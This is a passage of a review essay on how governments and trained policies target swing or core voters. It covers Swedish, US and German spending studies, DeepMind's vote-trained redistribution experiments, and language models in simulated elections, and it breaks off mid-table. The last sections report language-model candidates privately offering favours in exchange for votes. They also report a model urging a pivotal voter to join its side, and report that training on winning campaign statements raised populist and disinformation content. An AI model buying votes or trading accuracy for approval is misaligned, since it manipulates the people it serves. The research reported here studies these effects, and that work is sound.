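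Regions with more swing voters did better, and Dahlberg and Johansson judged the effect both statistically and economically significant. They found no sign that the government favoured its own supporters. This is close to what Lindbeck and Weibull's model predicts for a party that can put money wherever it likes. The main weakness is that the study covers only one programme and 20 regions, so a few places that happened to have both many undecided voters and good environmental projects could produce much of the pattern.

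### American federal spending

The results for the United States are very different. Larcinese, Snyder and Testa (2010), in *Testing Models of Distributive Politics using Exit Polls to Measure Voters' Preferences*, examined federal spending in the states from 1978 to 2002. To measure swing voters, they used exit polls that asked people leaving polling stations which party they normally identified with, regardless of how they had just voted. The average state had about 3,700 respondents in each four-year period.

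States with more independents received no more federal money than states with fewer, whether measured by total federal spending per person, spending excluding direct payments to individuals (such as pensions), or grants to state governments. States where Democrats and Republicans were evenly balanced also received no more, and where that relationship was statistically significant, they received less.

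The researchers also tried counting moderates, or people who were both moderate and independent. Only the last group was linked to higher spending, and only at the weak 10% significance level, after they adjusted for three states with unusually high spending.

Voters didn't seem to reward spending either. Among people with the same party and ideology, those in states that received more federal money were generally no more likely to vote for the incumbent president, governor or senator. If benefits don't win votes, the argument's second premise fails and a vote-seeker gains nothing from targeting. But the same result could also occur if both parties promise swing voters the same benefits, as they do in Lindbeck and Weibull's model. The benefits would then give those voters no reason to prefer either party, however much they valued the money. Larcinese and colleagues doubt this explanation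 because American parties have often proposed quite different spending.

The study's biggest weakness is probably its measure of swing voters, since Mayer found that many independents are not swing voters. State totals could also hide targeting of particular towns or industries.

Even if presidents want to favour swing states, they may be unable to. Larcinese and colleagues point out that Congress guards its control of the budget, that its committees are powerful, and that many grants depend on state governments' choices. Their review of earlier research found more support for swing targeting in other countries. In Australia, for example, marginal seats received a disproportionate share of grants for community sports. In India, states received more if they were both closely contested and aligned with the governing parties.

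### Tariffs and the weight of a swing-state voter

A tariff on an imported good helps domestic producers of that good and hurts its buyers. Because industries cluster in particular places, a government can use tariffs to favour some states over others without sending them any money.

Ma, McLaren and Chalak (2026), in *A Swing-State Theorem, with Evidence*, model an election in which most states lean towards one party or the other and a swing state leans towards neither. Competition leads the parties to maximise welfare with extra weight on people in the swing state. Applying the model to American tariffs, the researchers estimate that the welfare of a voter outside the swing states counts for 82% as much in policy as that of a voter inside them.

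This is the most direct evidence for the fifth premise, that winning votes reduces welfare. A government using these weights would take up to $1.22 from people in other states to give $1 to people in swing states, since 0.82 × 1.22 is about 1. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, welfare falls by 22 cents on the last dollar transferred. The estimate also avoids a problem with inferring weights from votes, which is that people with little at stake can't be told apart from people who are merely loyal. Its main weakness is that it relies on the model's assumptions about who gains from each tariff and why governments impose them.

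Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, using a method that doesn't assume any particular theory of elections. They estimate how imports of each good affect real earnings in each state and industry, then find the weights on different people that best explain American tariffs in 2017. If tariffs are high on goods whose import would hurt metalworkers, for example, they infer that policy gives metalworkers a high weight.

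The weights vary far more between industries than between states. Differences between industries explain 29% of the variation in tariffs, while differences between states explain 3%. People in the three most favoured industries (clothing, vehicles and metals) have weights 138% above the national average, compared with 7.5% for people in the three most favoured states (Florida, Vermont and Wyoming). Of these states, only Florida was closely contested in the 2016 presidential election. People in swing states don't have significantly higher weights than people in other states.

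The two sets of estimates are hard to reconcile. If a third of voters lived in swing states, giving everyone else 82% of a swing-state voter's weight would put swing-state voters about 14% above the national average, higher than even the three most favoured states in the second study. The studies also differ on lobbying. Ma and colleagues report that the bias towards swing states is orders of magnitude greater than the bias found in studies of "protection for sale", a theory in which organised industries pay politicians for tariffs. Adão and colleagues find that whether an industry lobbies explains about a fifth of the variation in weights.

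The conflict may arise because a tariff meant to please an industry also benefits the states where that industry is concentrated. Adão and colleagues estimate weights for industries and states together, which should help to separate the two. But their method assumes that any motives for tariffs left out of the analysis are unrelated to who gains from them. A government that protected an industry for national security would appear to care more about that industry's workers than it does.

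### Spending before elections

In established democracies, total spending and deficits don't reliably rise in election years. Drazen and Eslava (2006) argue in *Pork Barrel Cycles* that politicians try to win votes by changing what they spend money on, rather than by spending more. Before elections, Indian states spend more on public investment and less on running costs, leaving the overall balance unchanged. Studies of Mexico and Colombia found similar shifts, and Canadian provinces spend more on visible projects such as roads.

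Leaders have good reason not to borrow to pay for election-year spending. Across 74 countries between 1960 and 2003, election-year deficits didn't help leaders win re-election, and in developed countries and established democracies they reduced their chances. Israeli voters punished election-year deficits but rewarded high spending on development projects in the year before an election.

Drazen and Eslava's model offers one explanation for why voters might reward a project that they know a politician built to win their votes. In the model, politicians really do care more about some regions than others, but voters can't observe these preferences directly. Because the preferences last at least until the year after the election, a region that receives generous spending before the election has some reason to expect generous spending afterwards.

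Suppose an incumbent has 100 units of money to divide between two regions of equal size, one of which has more swing voters. Voters know that incumbents add 10 units to the swing region's share before an election. An incumbent who cares equally about both regions spends 60 in the swing region and 40 in the other, and voters correctly infer that both will get 50 after the election. If the incumbent had divided the money equally, voters in the swing region would have expected only 40 afterwards, and voters in the other region would have expected 60. The incumbent would have lost more votes in the swing region than they gained in the other.

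Targeting can therefore persist even when voters aren't deceived by it. If voters already knew how much the incumbent cared about each region, they would learn nothing from spending before the election, and the incumbent would have no reason to distort it. When voters are also unsure how many swing voters their region has, they can't tell exactly how much of the spending is meant to win votes, which changes how strongly they respond. If utility is logarithmic, the 60–40 division lowers welfare about as much as losing 2% of that year's budget.

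The evidence on timing supports only part of this account. Roads and buildings are easy to target, but an increase in construction before elections doesn't show that it happened where swing voters lived. Drazen and Eslava also simplify the problem by assuming that a politician's preferences are redrawn before each election, so earlier spending can't help voters predict later spending.

### When the money goes to supporters

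Some governments seem to favour their core voters instead. *Do Politicians Reward Core Supporters?* (2016) examines project grants that a German state government awarded to municipalities between 2008 and 2011, which were discretionary, like the Swedish grants. Municipalities received about 1.4% more per person for each additional percentage point of the vote that the governing party had won in the state election, or about 15% more for 10 points. A municipality's fiscal capacity, roughly its ability to raise its own revenue, didn't predict the grants, so they don't appear to have gone mainly to places short of money.

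*The Politics of Distribution* (Jurado, 2012) gives two reasons for such a pattern. Core voters may stay at home if their party neglects them, and they are easier to target than swing voters. A party's loyal supporters often share an occupation, a region or some other trait, whereas swing voters are simply the remaining voters. A farm subsidy can reach a rural party's supporters quite precisely, but no ordinary programme is available only to undecided voters. A trained policy that can pay each person separately wouldn't face this obstacle, so evidence from governments may understate how closely such a policy could target swing voters.

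Politicians may also help their supporters without thinking about votes. A party that believes in public housing will spend money where tenants live, and many of those tenants may already vote for it. *Particularism or Policy?* (Fu, 2023) finds that American federal grants flow disproportionately to presidents' core supporters, but the details of the pattern don't fit the usual explanations based on winning elections or building up the party. Steven Levitt and James Snyder, whose research Larcinese and colleagues review, found that programmes passed when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency favoured Democratic areas, while programmes passed under divided government did not. This is evidence that the party in power affects who benefits, but it could reflect either electoral strategy or sincere policy preferences.

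### Why the findings conflict

Almost all researchers have used election results to identify swing voters, typically by looking for places where the vote changes a lot from one election to the next. But spending can change how people vote. In the three imaginary states below, swing voters support whichever party spends more on them.

| State | Loyal to party D | Loyal to party R | Swing voters | Who spends more there | D's vote in four elections |
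|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | 40% | 20% | D, every time | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% |
| South | 60% | 40% | 0% | Neither | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% |
| West | 40% | 40% | 20% | D and R in turn | 60%, 40%, 60%, 40% |

A researcher who saw only the votes would conclude that West has swing voters and North has none. North would look like a stronghold that D was rewarding for loyalty, although D is paying for the support of swing voters there. Consistently targeting swing voters can therefore look like targeting core voters.

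Larcinese and colleagues measured this problem by simulating 50 states over 100 years. They chose how strongly spending depended on each type of voter, generated votes that responded to the spending, and then tried to recover that relationship with common statistical methods. They repeated this 10,000 times for each set of assumptions. The vote-based methods tended to find favouritism towards core voters even when there was none. Estimates of favouritism towards swing voters were usually too low, and some had the wrong sign.

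Vote changes identified swing voters fairly well when spending was mostly random, because random spending made their votes fluctuate. Vote changes identified them poorly when spending closely followed the swing voters. Larcinese and colleagues conclude that researchers can test the swing-voter hypothesis with voting data "only insofar as it is false".

This should lower confidence in the German result, which relies on the governing party's vote share, though we can't tell from the simulations how much of the 1.4% is spurious. Using votes from before the spending helps only partly, because budgets change slowly and people may have voted in response to promises that the government later kept. Survey measures are better, but the problem remains if the same analysis also includes measures based on votes, as some of Dahlberg and Johansson's comparisons did.

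Differences in need can also look like political favouritism. A state with many retired people receives more federal money because of pensions and medical care, whatever its residents think of the president. If retired people are also more loyal to one party, this spending can look like a reward for loyalty. Larcinese and colleagues allow for income, population and the shares of elderly people and schoolchildren, but no such list covers every difference in need. Comparing each state with itself over time removes permanent differences in need. It also removes most differences in partisanship, because partisanship changes slowly, and this makes a real effect harder to detect.

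The studies also differ in how much freedom politicians had to decide who received money. Swedish ministers could choose among applicants for the environmental grants, while much American federal spending goes to anyone who meets fixed criteria. Governments could therefore target swing voters through a small discretionary programme, and the targeting would barely show in total spending. Politicians can also favour particular places through fixed criteria, because they choose the criteria when they write the formula.

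On balance, the evidence suggests that some governments favour swing voters when they are free to. It doesn't support a general rule that swing voters get more, and for the United States the best studies disagree even about the same policy.

### What targeting costs

Evidence that a government favours swing voters doesn't show how much welfare is lost, because a bias can be large enough to detect and still do little harm. Suppose a government divides a budget between two equal groups, gives one group 82% of the other's weight, and can move money without waste. With logarithmic utility, the favoured group gets about 55% of the money, and the welfare loss is equivalent to throwing away only 0.5% of the budget. The loss was 25% in the earlier example, where one group had five times the other's weight.

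Tariffs are more wasteful than cash because they also distort what people buy and produce. If the government gives people elsewhere 82% of the weight it gives people in swing states, it stops raising a tariff when the last dollar for swing states costs everyone else $1.22. If the waste starts at zero and rises steadily with the amount transferred, it averages 11 cents per dollar. This is a rough calculation for one simple case, and Adão and colleagues would dispute the 82% weight.

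They estimate that one person in a hundred gains at least $2,814 from the politically motivated part of tariff policy, which favours some Americans over others, and that one in ten loses at least $624. These sums mostly reflect favouritism between industries, and they don't measure the overall welfare loss, since one person's gain offsets part of another's loss.

In the model in *The Division of Understanding* (2026), better-informed groups again attract more spending, but the welfare loss is smaller when candidates can target fewer public services. Suppose half the population is three times as well informed as the other half, and utility from each service is logarithmic. The loss is equivalent to 13% of the budget if candidates can target every service, and about 3% if they can target only a fifth of them.

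That result assumes that everyone benefits equally from the same services. But grants pay for projects of very different value in places with very different needs, so an unequal division might be better than an equal one. To find out how much welfare Sweden lost by favouring swing regions, researchers would have to estimate the benefits of the projects the government funded and those it turned down.

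## Experiments with redistribution policies trained on votes

Laboratory games avoid some of the problems of studying government budgets because researchers set each person's starting money and can record every payment and vote. Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the founding experiment with a policy trained on votes, testing it on people playing for real money.

### The investment game

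Each game has four players. The head player receives 10 coins in every round, and the three tail players each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group. Players privately decide how many of their coins to put into a fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a redistribution policy then pays all of it back to the players.

Each group of four played ten practice rounds with equal sharing, then ten rounds under one policy and ten under a rival. Nobody explained the policies, so players had to learn from experience how each one responded to their contributions. They then voted on which policy should run four more paid rounds. Each vote added 25 percentage points to a policy's chance of being used, however the others voted, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

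Because the policy must pay out the whole fund, the players' total income in a round is their combined endowment plus 0.6 coins for each coin they contribute. If a coin is worth the same to everyone, a policy can change welfare only by changing how much players contribute. In the five-person example, by contrast, welfare fell because cash replaced a more valuable shared good.

Koster and colleagues chose three simple rules for comparison. The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone the same. Each coin put into the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but the giver gets back only 0.4, so each player does best by giving nothing while the others give. Contributions under this rule fell from round to round. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution. Each player then does best by giving everything, but the head player stays much richer than the others.

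The liberal egalitarian rule pays people in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they contribute, so a tail player who gives 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as a head player who gives 10 out of 10. A selfish head player gains from giving everything only if the others are rich enough. If all four players give everything, each gets a quarter of the fund, which is 6.4 coins when the tail players have 2 each and 8.8 when they have 4. In both cases the head player would do better to keep the original 10. When the tail players have 6 each, a quarter of the fund is 11.2 coins, so the head player does better by giving everything than by giving nothing. In a first experiment with 756 people, head players did contribute less under this rule when the others were poorer.

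The researchers also ran a tournament in which many blends of these rules competed for simulated votes. The liberal egalitarian rule won, so they used it as the fixed rival during training.

### What the reward favoured

Koster and colleagues based the simulated players' contributions on about 4,000 records of earlier games. For votes, they used a formula, because pilot studies had suggested that people judged a policy mainly by what it paid them relative to their endowment. A simulated player votes for policy A over policy B with probability

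1/(1 + e^(−1.4(R_A − R_B))),

where R is the player's payout from the fund divided by their endowment, added up over the rounds. The system's reward was the sum of these probabilities over the four players, averaged over many simulated games. This is a vote-share reward.

When the two policies pay a player about the same, each extra unit of R adds 0.35 votes, a quarter of the slope of 1.4. One more coin raises R by 1/2 for a tail player with 2 coins, which adds 0.175 votes, and by 1/10 for the head player, which adds only 0.035.

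This five-to-one ratio makes the poorer players the easily moved voters in this game. The ratio would be the same with one tail player and three head players, so it doesn't come from the poorer players being the majority. It doesn't come from their being pivotal either, because the reward gives pivotal votes no extra value.

The ratio doesn't measure need either, because Koster and colleagues assigned endowments at random and paid everyone in a group the same amount per coin. If endowments represented people's actual wealth and utility were logarithmic, a coin would be worth about five times as much to someone with 2 coins as to someone with 10, and the reward would weight small payments in the same way as welfare.

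The poorer players lose their advantage once their votes are secure. If one policy pays a 2-coin tail player just one coin more per round than its rival, this player is 99.9% likely to vote for it after ten rounds. The same extra coin per round gives an 80% chance of winning the head player's vote. Once the tail player's vote is nearly certain, paying them more adds almost nothing to the policy's expected votes, much as in the five-person example. The slope doesn't seem to have been critical, since Koster and colleagues report similar policies for a wide range of values.

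The formula also leaves out the coins that players keep. Suppose a head player contributes 10 coins and gets 6.4 back under one policy, but contributes nothing and gets nothing under another. The player ends each round with 6.4 coins under the first policy and 10 under the second, yet the simulated vote goes to the first. The reward therefore encourages large contributions even from players who lose coins by making them. Larger contributions raise the group's total income in this game.

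Real votes fit the formula only partly. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the preprint of the study, Koster and colleagues found that payout relative to endowment was the only measure that predicted votes against every rival rule. But against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, the evidence for an effect of absolute payout was stronger. If people respond to the number of coins as well as to the ratio, the true difference between tail and head players is smaller than five to one.

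Voters also considered more than their own interests. After voting, they answered questions comparing the two policies. Their opinion of which would be better for them personally was by far the best predictor of their vote, but their opinions about fairness and about what was best for everyone also predicted it.

### Who voted for the trained policy

Koster and colleagues called the result of this training the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM. It pays people according to the fraction of their endowment that they contribute, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

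The table gives the percentage of people who voted for HCRM against each rival, calculated from the counts that Koster and colleagues published. The figures in brackets are for tail players and head players separately.

| Coins per tail player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 (67, 27) | 66 (81, 20) | 46 (41, 61) |
| 4 | 70 (81, 40) | 67 (85, 11) | 52 (49, 60) |
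| 6 | 63 (70, 41) | 61 (72, 30) | 58 (57, 63) |
| 8 | 69 (68, 72) | 59 (70, 26) | 52 (56, 40) |
| 10 | 71 (71, 71) | 62 (60, 66) | 65 (65, 62) |

Across all conditions, HCRM won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. The libertarian figure should probably be 62.8%, because the published counts by condition add up to 450 votes out of 716, while the article's text divides 450 by 740.

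The preprint and the published article also report different vote totals for the most unequal condition, where HCRM faced the liberal egalitarian rule and tail players had 2 coins. A table in the preprint gives HCRM 162 of 372 votes (43.5%), while the published article gives it 162 of 352 (46.0%). The published count is probably right, since the five published conditions add up to the 1,744 votes reported in the text and those in the preprint don't. The text of both versions also gives a figure of 47.4%, but this combines the groups with 2-coin and 4-coin tail players and uses the preprint's totals. With the published totals, it would be 48.8%.

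The vote between HCRM and the libertarian rule is the clearest case of a majority outvoting a minority. When endowments were unequal, 77% of tail players chose HCRM, but only 22% of head players did. HCRM gave more of the proceeds to the tail players, who had three of the four votes.

The contest with the liberal egalitarian rule doesn't fit this pattern. In the most unequal condition, 61% of head players preferred HCRM, but only 41% of tail players did. A policy trained to win votes therefore did better with the rich minority than with the poor majority. People in the same group played together, so their votes aren't independent, and the 41% is less certain than it would be with 264 independent votes. But these results give no sign that HCRM won the majority's support at the head player's expense.

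The simulated voters did not reproduce how real votes varied across conditions. According to the preprint, they gave HCRM between 51% and 52% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule in every condition. Real people gave it 46% in the most unequal condition and 65% when everyone had the same endowment. These errors were much larger than the narrow margins the system was being trained to win.

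Koster and colleagues also tested whether people could do better at the same task. They recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for about an hour, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The tail players in these games had 4 coins each. Of the new players who experienced both kinds of referee, 62.4% preferred HCRM. The human referees were less willing to give the head player a low payout and rewarded tail players too little for contributing generously. The trained policy was harsher on the head player than the human referees, who had the same incentive to win votes, though its harshness depended on how much that player contributed.

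### A policy that neglected the head player

The experiment's most direct test of the argument came from a second trained policy, the rational mechanism. Koster and colleagues trained it in the same way as HCRM, with simulated players who voted by the same formula. The only difference was that HCRM's players imitated people's contributions, while these players started with a random contribution and adjusted it after every round in whichever direction would raise their own income if the others didn't change theirs.

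When endowments were unequal, the rational mechanism learned to pay mainly the tail players and neglect the head player, as the argument would predict, since the tail players had three of the four votes and each of their votes took fewer coins to win. But when real people played under this policy, head players soon stopped contributing. Groups earned less than they did under HCRM, and 57.2% of the 736 participants preferred HCRM.

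The table shows why neglect can backfire when the head player has 10 coins and the tail players have 2 each, assuming the tail players always contribute everything.

| What happens in a round | Fund after growth | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head gives 10, equal payouts | 25.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 25.6 |
| Head gives 10 and gets 10 back | 25.6 | 10 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
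| Head gives 10, libertarian rule | 25.6 | 16 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| Head gives nothing and gets nothing | 9.6 | 10 | 3.2 | 19.6 |

The head player owns 10 of the group's 16 coins, so the fund shrinks by more than 60% if this player stops contributing. The tail players then get 3.2 coins each, the same as under the libertarian rule. Neglecting the head player therefore leaves this player 6 coins worse off than under that rule and makes no one better off. A policy that paid the head player just over 10 coins would make contributing everything worthwhile for this player and leave almost 5.2 coins for each tail player.

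Keeping the head player contributing would both win votes and raise the group's income, so repeated contributions can protect a minority. However, the rational mechanism was also trained on ten-round games and still learned to neglect the head player. The protection depended on simulated players who reacted to neglect as real people do.

It is puzzling that the system didn't learn from selfish simulated players that a neglected head player stops contributing, since a selfish head player should be the first to stop. One possible explanation is that the simulated players considered only whether a slightly larger or smaller contribution would raise their income. Suppose a head player has 10 coins and would get 3 back for contributing 9, or 5 back for contributing all 10. Contributing the last coin raises the player's income from 4 to 5, so the simulated player contributes everything, although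 contributing nothing would leave 10. The policy could then pay the tail players almost 7 coins each. A real head player would be much more likely to notice the loss and stop contributing. This explanation is a conjecture, but it illustrates how a mistake in a model of people could make neglecting the head player look like a good strategy.

The votes against the rational mechanism also complicate Koster and colleagues' explanation of its defeat.

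| Coins per tail player | Tail players preferring HCRM | Head players preferring HCRM | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| 4 | 46% | 67% | 51% |
| 6 | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| 8 | 65% | 63% | 64% |
| 10 | 48% | 49% | 48% |

Koster and colleagues conclude that neglecting the head player failed even under the most unequal endowments, because losing this player's contributions hurt everyone. But in the two most unequal conditions, the tail players were almost evenly split, with 106 of 219 preferring HCRM, and HCRM's lead came from the head players. If the rational mechanism had needed only the majority's support, it would have done about as well as HCRM.

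If tail players voted against the rational mechanism because of lost contributions, they should also have objected to it most when they were poorest. Keeping the head player in the game could raise a 2-coin tail player's income from 3.2 to 5.2 coins, or by more than 60%, but an 8-coin tail player's income only from 12.8 to 14.8, or by about 16%. The votes show the opposite pattern. Perhaps HCRM also failed to keep head players contributing when they were much richer than the others, which would have removed its advantage. The overall result is still good evidence that a policy can lose votes by neglecting a productive minority, but it is weaker evidence that the majority will always vote against such a policy.

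### Training against a copy

HCRM's training depended on a formula for votes and a fixed rival, both chosen by the researchers. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed both in *HCMD-zero*. Their system began with a random policy and improved by competing against copies of itself in the same investment game.

In each cycle, groups of four people played two games under the current policy and voted for the one they preferred. The policy was the same in both games, so they differed only because people behaved differently. The researchers used these votes to fit a model of people's preferences. The model could use every player's endowment, contributions and payouts, so a simulated vote could depend on how the policy treated others. They then trained the policy against a copy of itself to win more simulated votes, and recruited new groups to play under the improved version.

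After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the policy had stopped improving. In a final test with new people, it won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. Balaguer and colleagues report a p-value just below 0.06, slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Tacchetti and colleagues, whose 2025 review covers both studies, describe the policy as more popular than strong baselines, but the evidence is fairly weak. The group's contributions and the balance between total income and equality were about the same as under the liberal egalitarian rule.

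The policy resembled HCRM, although the system used only about a quarter as much data. It also became harsher towards people who contributed little. In groups with 8-coin tail players, a head player who gave nothing while the others gave 2 coins each received about 17% of the fund after the fourth cycle and 6% after the seventh. The similarity to HCRM suggests that its main features didn't depend on the exact formula for votes. Many of the same researchers ran both studies, so this isn't an independent replication.

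Neither study found the majority cycles that can occur when people divide a fixed sum. In Koster and colleagues' tournament, no rules beat one another in a circle. In the second study, each new version of the policy won more simulated votes than earlier versions, until the gains became negligible.

The design of the game makes this less surprising. In the earlier example, the cycle began when two of three identical people took the third person's share. The policies here couldn't treat tail players with the same endowment differently unless they had contributed different amounts. A policy could favour the head player over the tail players or the reverse, but it couldn't favour the head player and two particular tail players over the others. Votes also varied with chance, which tends to make a stable division easier to reach. A policy that could recognise individuals might still cycle.

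According to Balaguer and colleagues, a majority vote decided which policy ran the third game in the second study, whereas votes in the first study only set the odds of each policy being chosen. But both systems were trained with a reward based on vote share, so training gave neither an incentive to favour pivotal voters. Tacchetti and colleagues say the first study also used simple majority rule, but this doesn't match the procedure in the original article.

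The original data are public in DeepMind's *hcmd dai*, so researchers could still check whether a majority in each group of four preferred HCRM, which is what a victory reward would have measured.

### Loyalties, identities and poor minorities

Neither experiment could test whether a trained policy favours swing voters over core voters, because the players had no prior loyalty to either policy. They knew the policies only as referees with different letters, colours and symbols. Tail players' votes were easier to win, but tail players were also poorer, more numerous and able to contribute less. A policy that paid them well could have been responding to any of these differences.

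To separate the effects of endowment and loyalty, researchers could give everyone the same endowment and create loyalties, for instance by paying some players a bonus whenever a particular referee won the vote.

Besides ignoring who sat in which seat, HCRM had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could identify a person whose vote was easy to win only from that person's endowment or current contribution. Koster and colleagues restricted it this way partly to protect privacy and to make its policy easier to understand.

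In every unequal game, the minority was a single rich player. In DeepMind's summary of the study, the researchers say they chose this design because the better-off are a minority in most societies. They acknowledge that a system trained on votes could favour a majority over a minority (the "tyranny of the majority"), but consider this problem less acute when the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. That is a reasonable defence of taking from the rich to help the poor, but it offers little reassurance about poor minorities.

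Suppose three players had 10 coins each and one had 2. If everyone contributed everything, the fund would grow to 51.2 coins. If the policy neglected the poor player, who then stopped contributing, the fund would still grow to 48, and the other three could have 16 each. Paying the poor player 2 coins to keep contributing would raise the others' shares to only 16.4 each. The earlier group lost much more when its rich head player stopped contributing, so the risk of losing contributions would protect a poor minority far less than a rich one.

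The vote formula would give this player some protection, because a coin would still win five times as many votes from them as from a richer player when the rival's offer was similar. But if the policy paid the poor player half a coin more per round than its rival, it would have a 97% chance of winning their vote after ten rounds. Paying them more would then add almost nothing to that chance, however little the rival offered. How much the poor player received would therefore depend on how much the rival paid them.

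In the preprint, Koster and colleagues say that the tyranny of the majority has no straightforward solution, and they neither recommend nor reject adding protections for minorities to the reward. Balaguer and colleagues also warn that a policy shaped by its population is "only as good as the democratic process allows".

The most direct test of whether votes lead a system away from welfare would compare a vote-trained policy with one trained on total income, using the same players and the same game. Neither study made this comparison, though related work shows that it is feasible. In *The Good Shepherd* (2022), a policy trained to raise total income in a similar four-player game outperformed standard rules with real people. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained a policy on total income in another game about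 sharing a common resource.

Tacchetti and colleagues raise two further problems that would matter outside the laboratory. Simulated players that imitate past behaviour may fail to predict a sudden change in how a whole group acts, such as the collapse of contributions after a few people stop giving. People who know that a system will learn from their votes may also vote strategically to influence its later policy. In Koster and colleagues' experiment, honest voting was the best way for players to get the policy they preferred in the bonus rounds, but people who expected to live under the final policy might have reason to exaggerate how much it took to win their support.

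## Language models that seek votes or raters' approval

The redistribution policies in the investment game could win votes only by changing payments, but language models can also campaign and bargain. Researchers have made them candidates in elections in simulated societies, and developers already train chatbots on people's choices between answers.

### Tax planners who must win elections

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy whose workers are copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy has a written persona, such as a teacher or an entrepreneur, and decides how many hours to work. A planner, also a language model, sets income tax rates, and the revenue goes back to everyone in equal shares, as in Meltzer and Richard's model. In some runs, the workers vote at the end of each tax year on who should be planner, after reading the candidates' reasoning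 and proposed rates.

In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other. Their utilities stayed at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. This looks like one of Riker's minimum winning coalitions, since two out of three is the smallest possible majority. But a less skilled worker would earn less under any planner, and workers in this run also lost utility when taxes conflicted with their persona's beliefs. Running the same three workers under an unelected planner would show how much of the gap came from the elections. The planner also had limited ways to favour anyone. A higher top rate takes money only from high earners, and lower rates shrink the equal payments that matter most to low earners, but no tax schedule can treat two people with the same income differently.

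With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a new planner chose good tax rates and drifted when one chose badly. Karten and colleagues suggest that this turnover can sometimes do better than a fixed tax schedule, because elections keep introducing new schedules. Such repeated changes in tax rates are consistent with McKelvey's theorem, since the rates for the three income brackets can vary independently, but random variation in the candidates' proposals could also produce them.

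In its reasoning, one candidate proposed lower taxes on middle incomes and a small increase above $1 million, so that the plan would sound fair to "the median voter". The candidate also expected the plan to win over founders without provoking teachers, and to protect the candidate's own business. This reasoning therefore describes a coalition at least as much as a median voter. A language model can also pick up this vocabulary from political writing in its training data, without any experience of elections.

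These runs are weak evidence about training on votes, because the model was never trained on them and only had records of earlier results added to its prompts. Karten and colleagues describe only two voting runs, one for each size of society, both using the same small model. In tests of how well different models set taxes, GPT-4o reached 98% of the best achievable welfare and Llama 90%, so stronger models might also govern differently once elected.

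### Private offers for votes

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Seyedin, Yun and colleagues let elected models reward or punish individual voters. Each round, five models receive 20 tokens each and decide how much to put into a shared fund, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among them. Every five rounds, all five vote to make one of them manager, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens per round on rewards and another 10 on punishments. Each token spent adds 3 tokens to the recipient's earnings if it is a reward and removes 3 if it is a punishment.

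Candidates can send private messages before the vote. The table shows how many times per 100 turns each model privately offered a favour in exchange for a vote, with and without a manager's salary of 5 tokens per round.

| Model | No salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
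| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The salary is worth 25 tokens between elections. A manager who spends 5 of them on one voter keeps 20, and the voter receives 15. Buying one vote can also be enough to win, because an incumbent who votes for itself then wins outright if the other three voters choose three different candidates.

Split votes of this kind kept managers in office. Single-model groups kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48 elections. The yearly turnover in the 100-worker economy may have been possible because voters there chose between the incumbent and a challenger.

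The offers were not entirely spontaneous, because the prompts told the models to maximise their own earnings and mentioned that candidates could send private "deal messages". Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials of each set-up and give no margins of error. They sorted messages by content, not by how the recipient was likely to vote, so the results can't show whether candidates courted undecided or pivotal voters. Of the deals the researchers could trace from vote to reward, both sides kept 18%, voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. Stokes's party machines could solve the problem of broken deals because their organisers lived among the voters for years.

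The game also cannot show that buying votes lowers welfare. Each token a manager spends on rewards gives the recipient 3, so paying for a vote raises the group's total earnings. Seyedin and colleagues found that groups managed by Claude, one of the two most frequent dealmakers, earned the most.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a transcript with a clearer appeal to a pivotal voter. In the ninth round of a leadership election, one model wrote to another that the recipient held "the decisive balance" and asked it to join the sender's side. This is only one message, and the sender could offer nothing but a quick end to the election.

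Elections among language models can also raise welfare. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) studied groups of models that harvest from a shared stock, which regrows between rounds unless they take too much. Candidates wrote harvesting policies, and the voters most often chose candidates whose prompts told them to care about the group's total. Elected leadership raised welfare by 55.4% and made the stock last more than twice as long. Leaders had little to give their supporters, because each model decided for itself how much to harvest. The candidates' values came from their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what a candidate would learn from trying to win.

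### Training on statements that win votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on simulated votes. They gave a model the biographies of 1,024 American congressional candidates and had it write competing campaign statements for each one. Twenty simulated voters, each a copy of GPT-4o mini with a different persona, chose between two statements. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the statements that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments.

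This is a victory reward, because training keeps the winning statement whether the vote was 11 to 9 or 20 to 0. The table compares trained models with the originals on 1,024 new candidates. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which statements contained populism or disinformation.

| Model and training | Votes won against the original | Populist statements, before and after | Disinformation, before and after |
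|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning statements | 52.4% | 26.7% → 30.0% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
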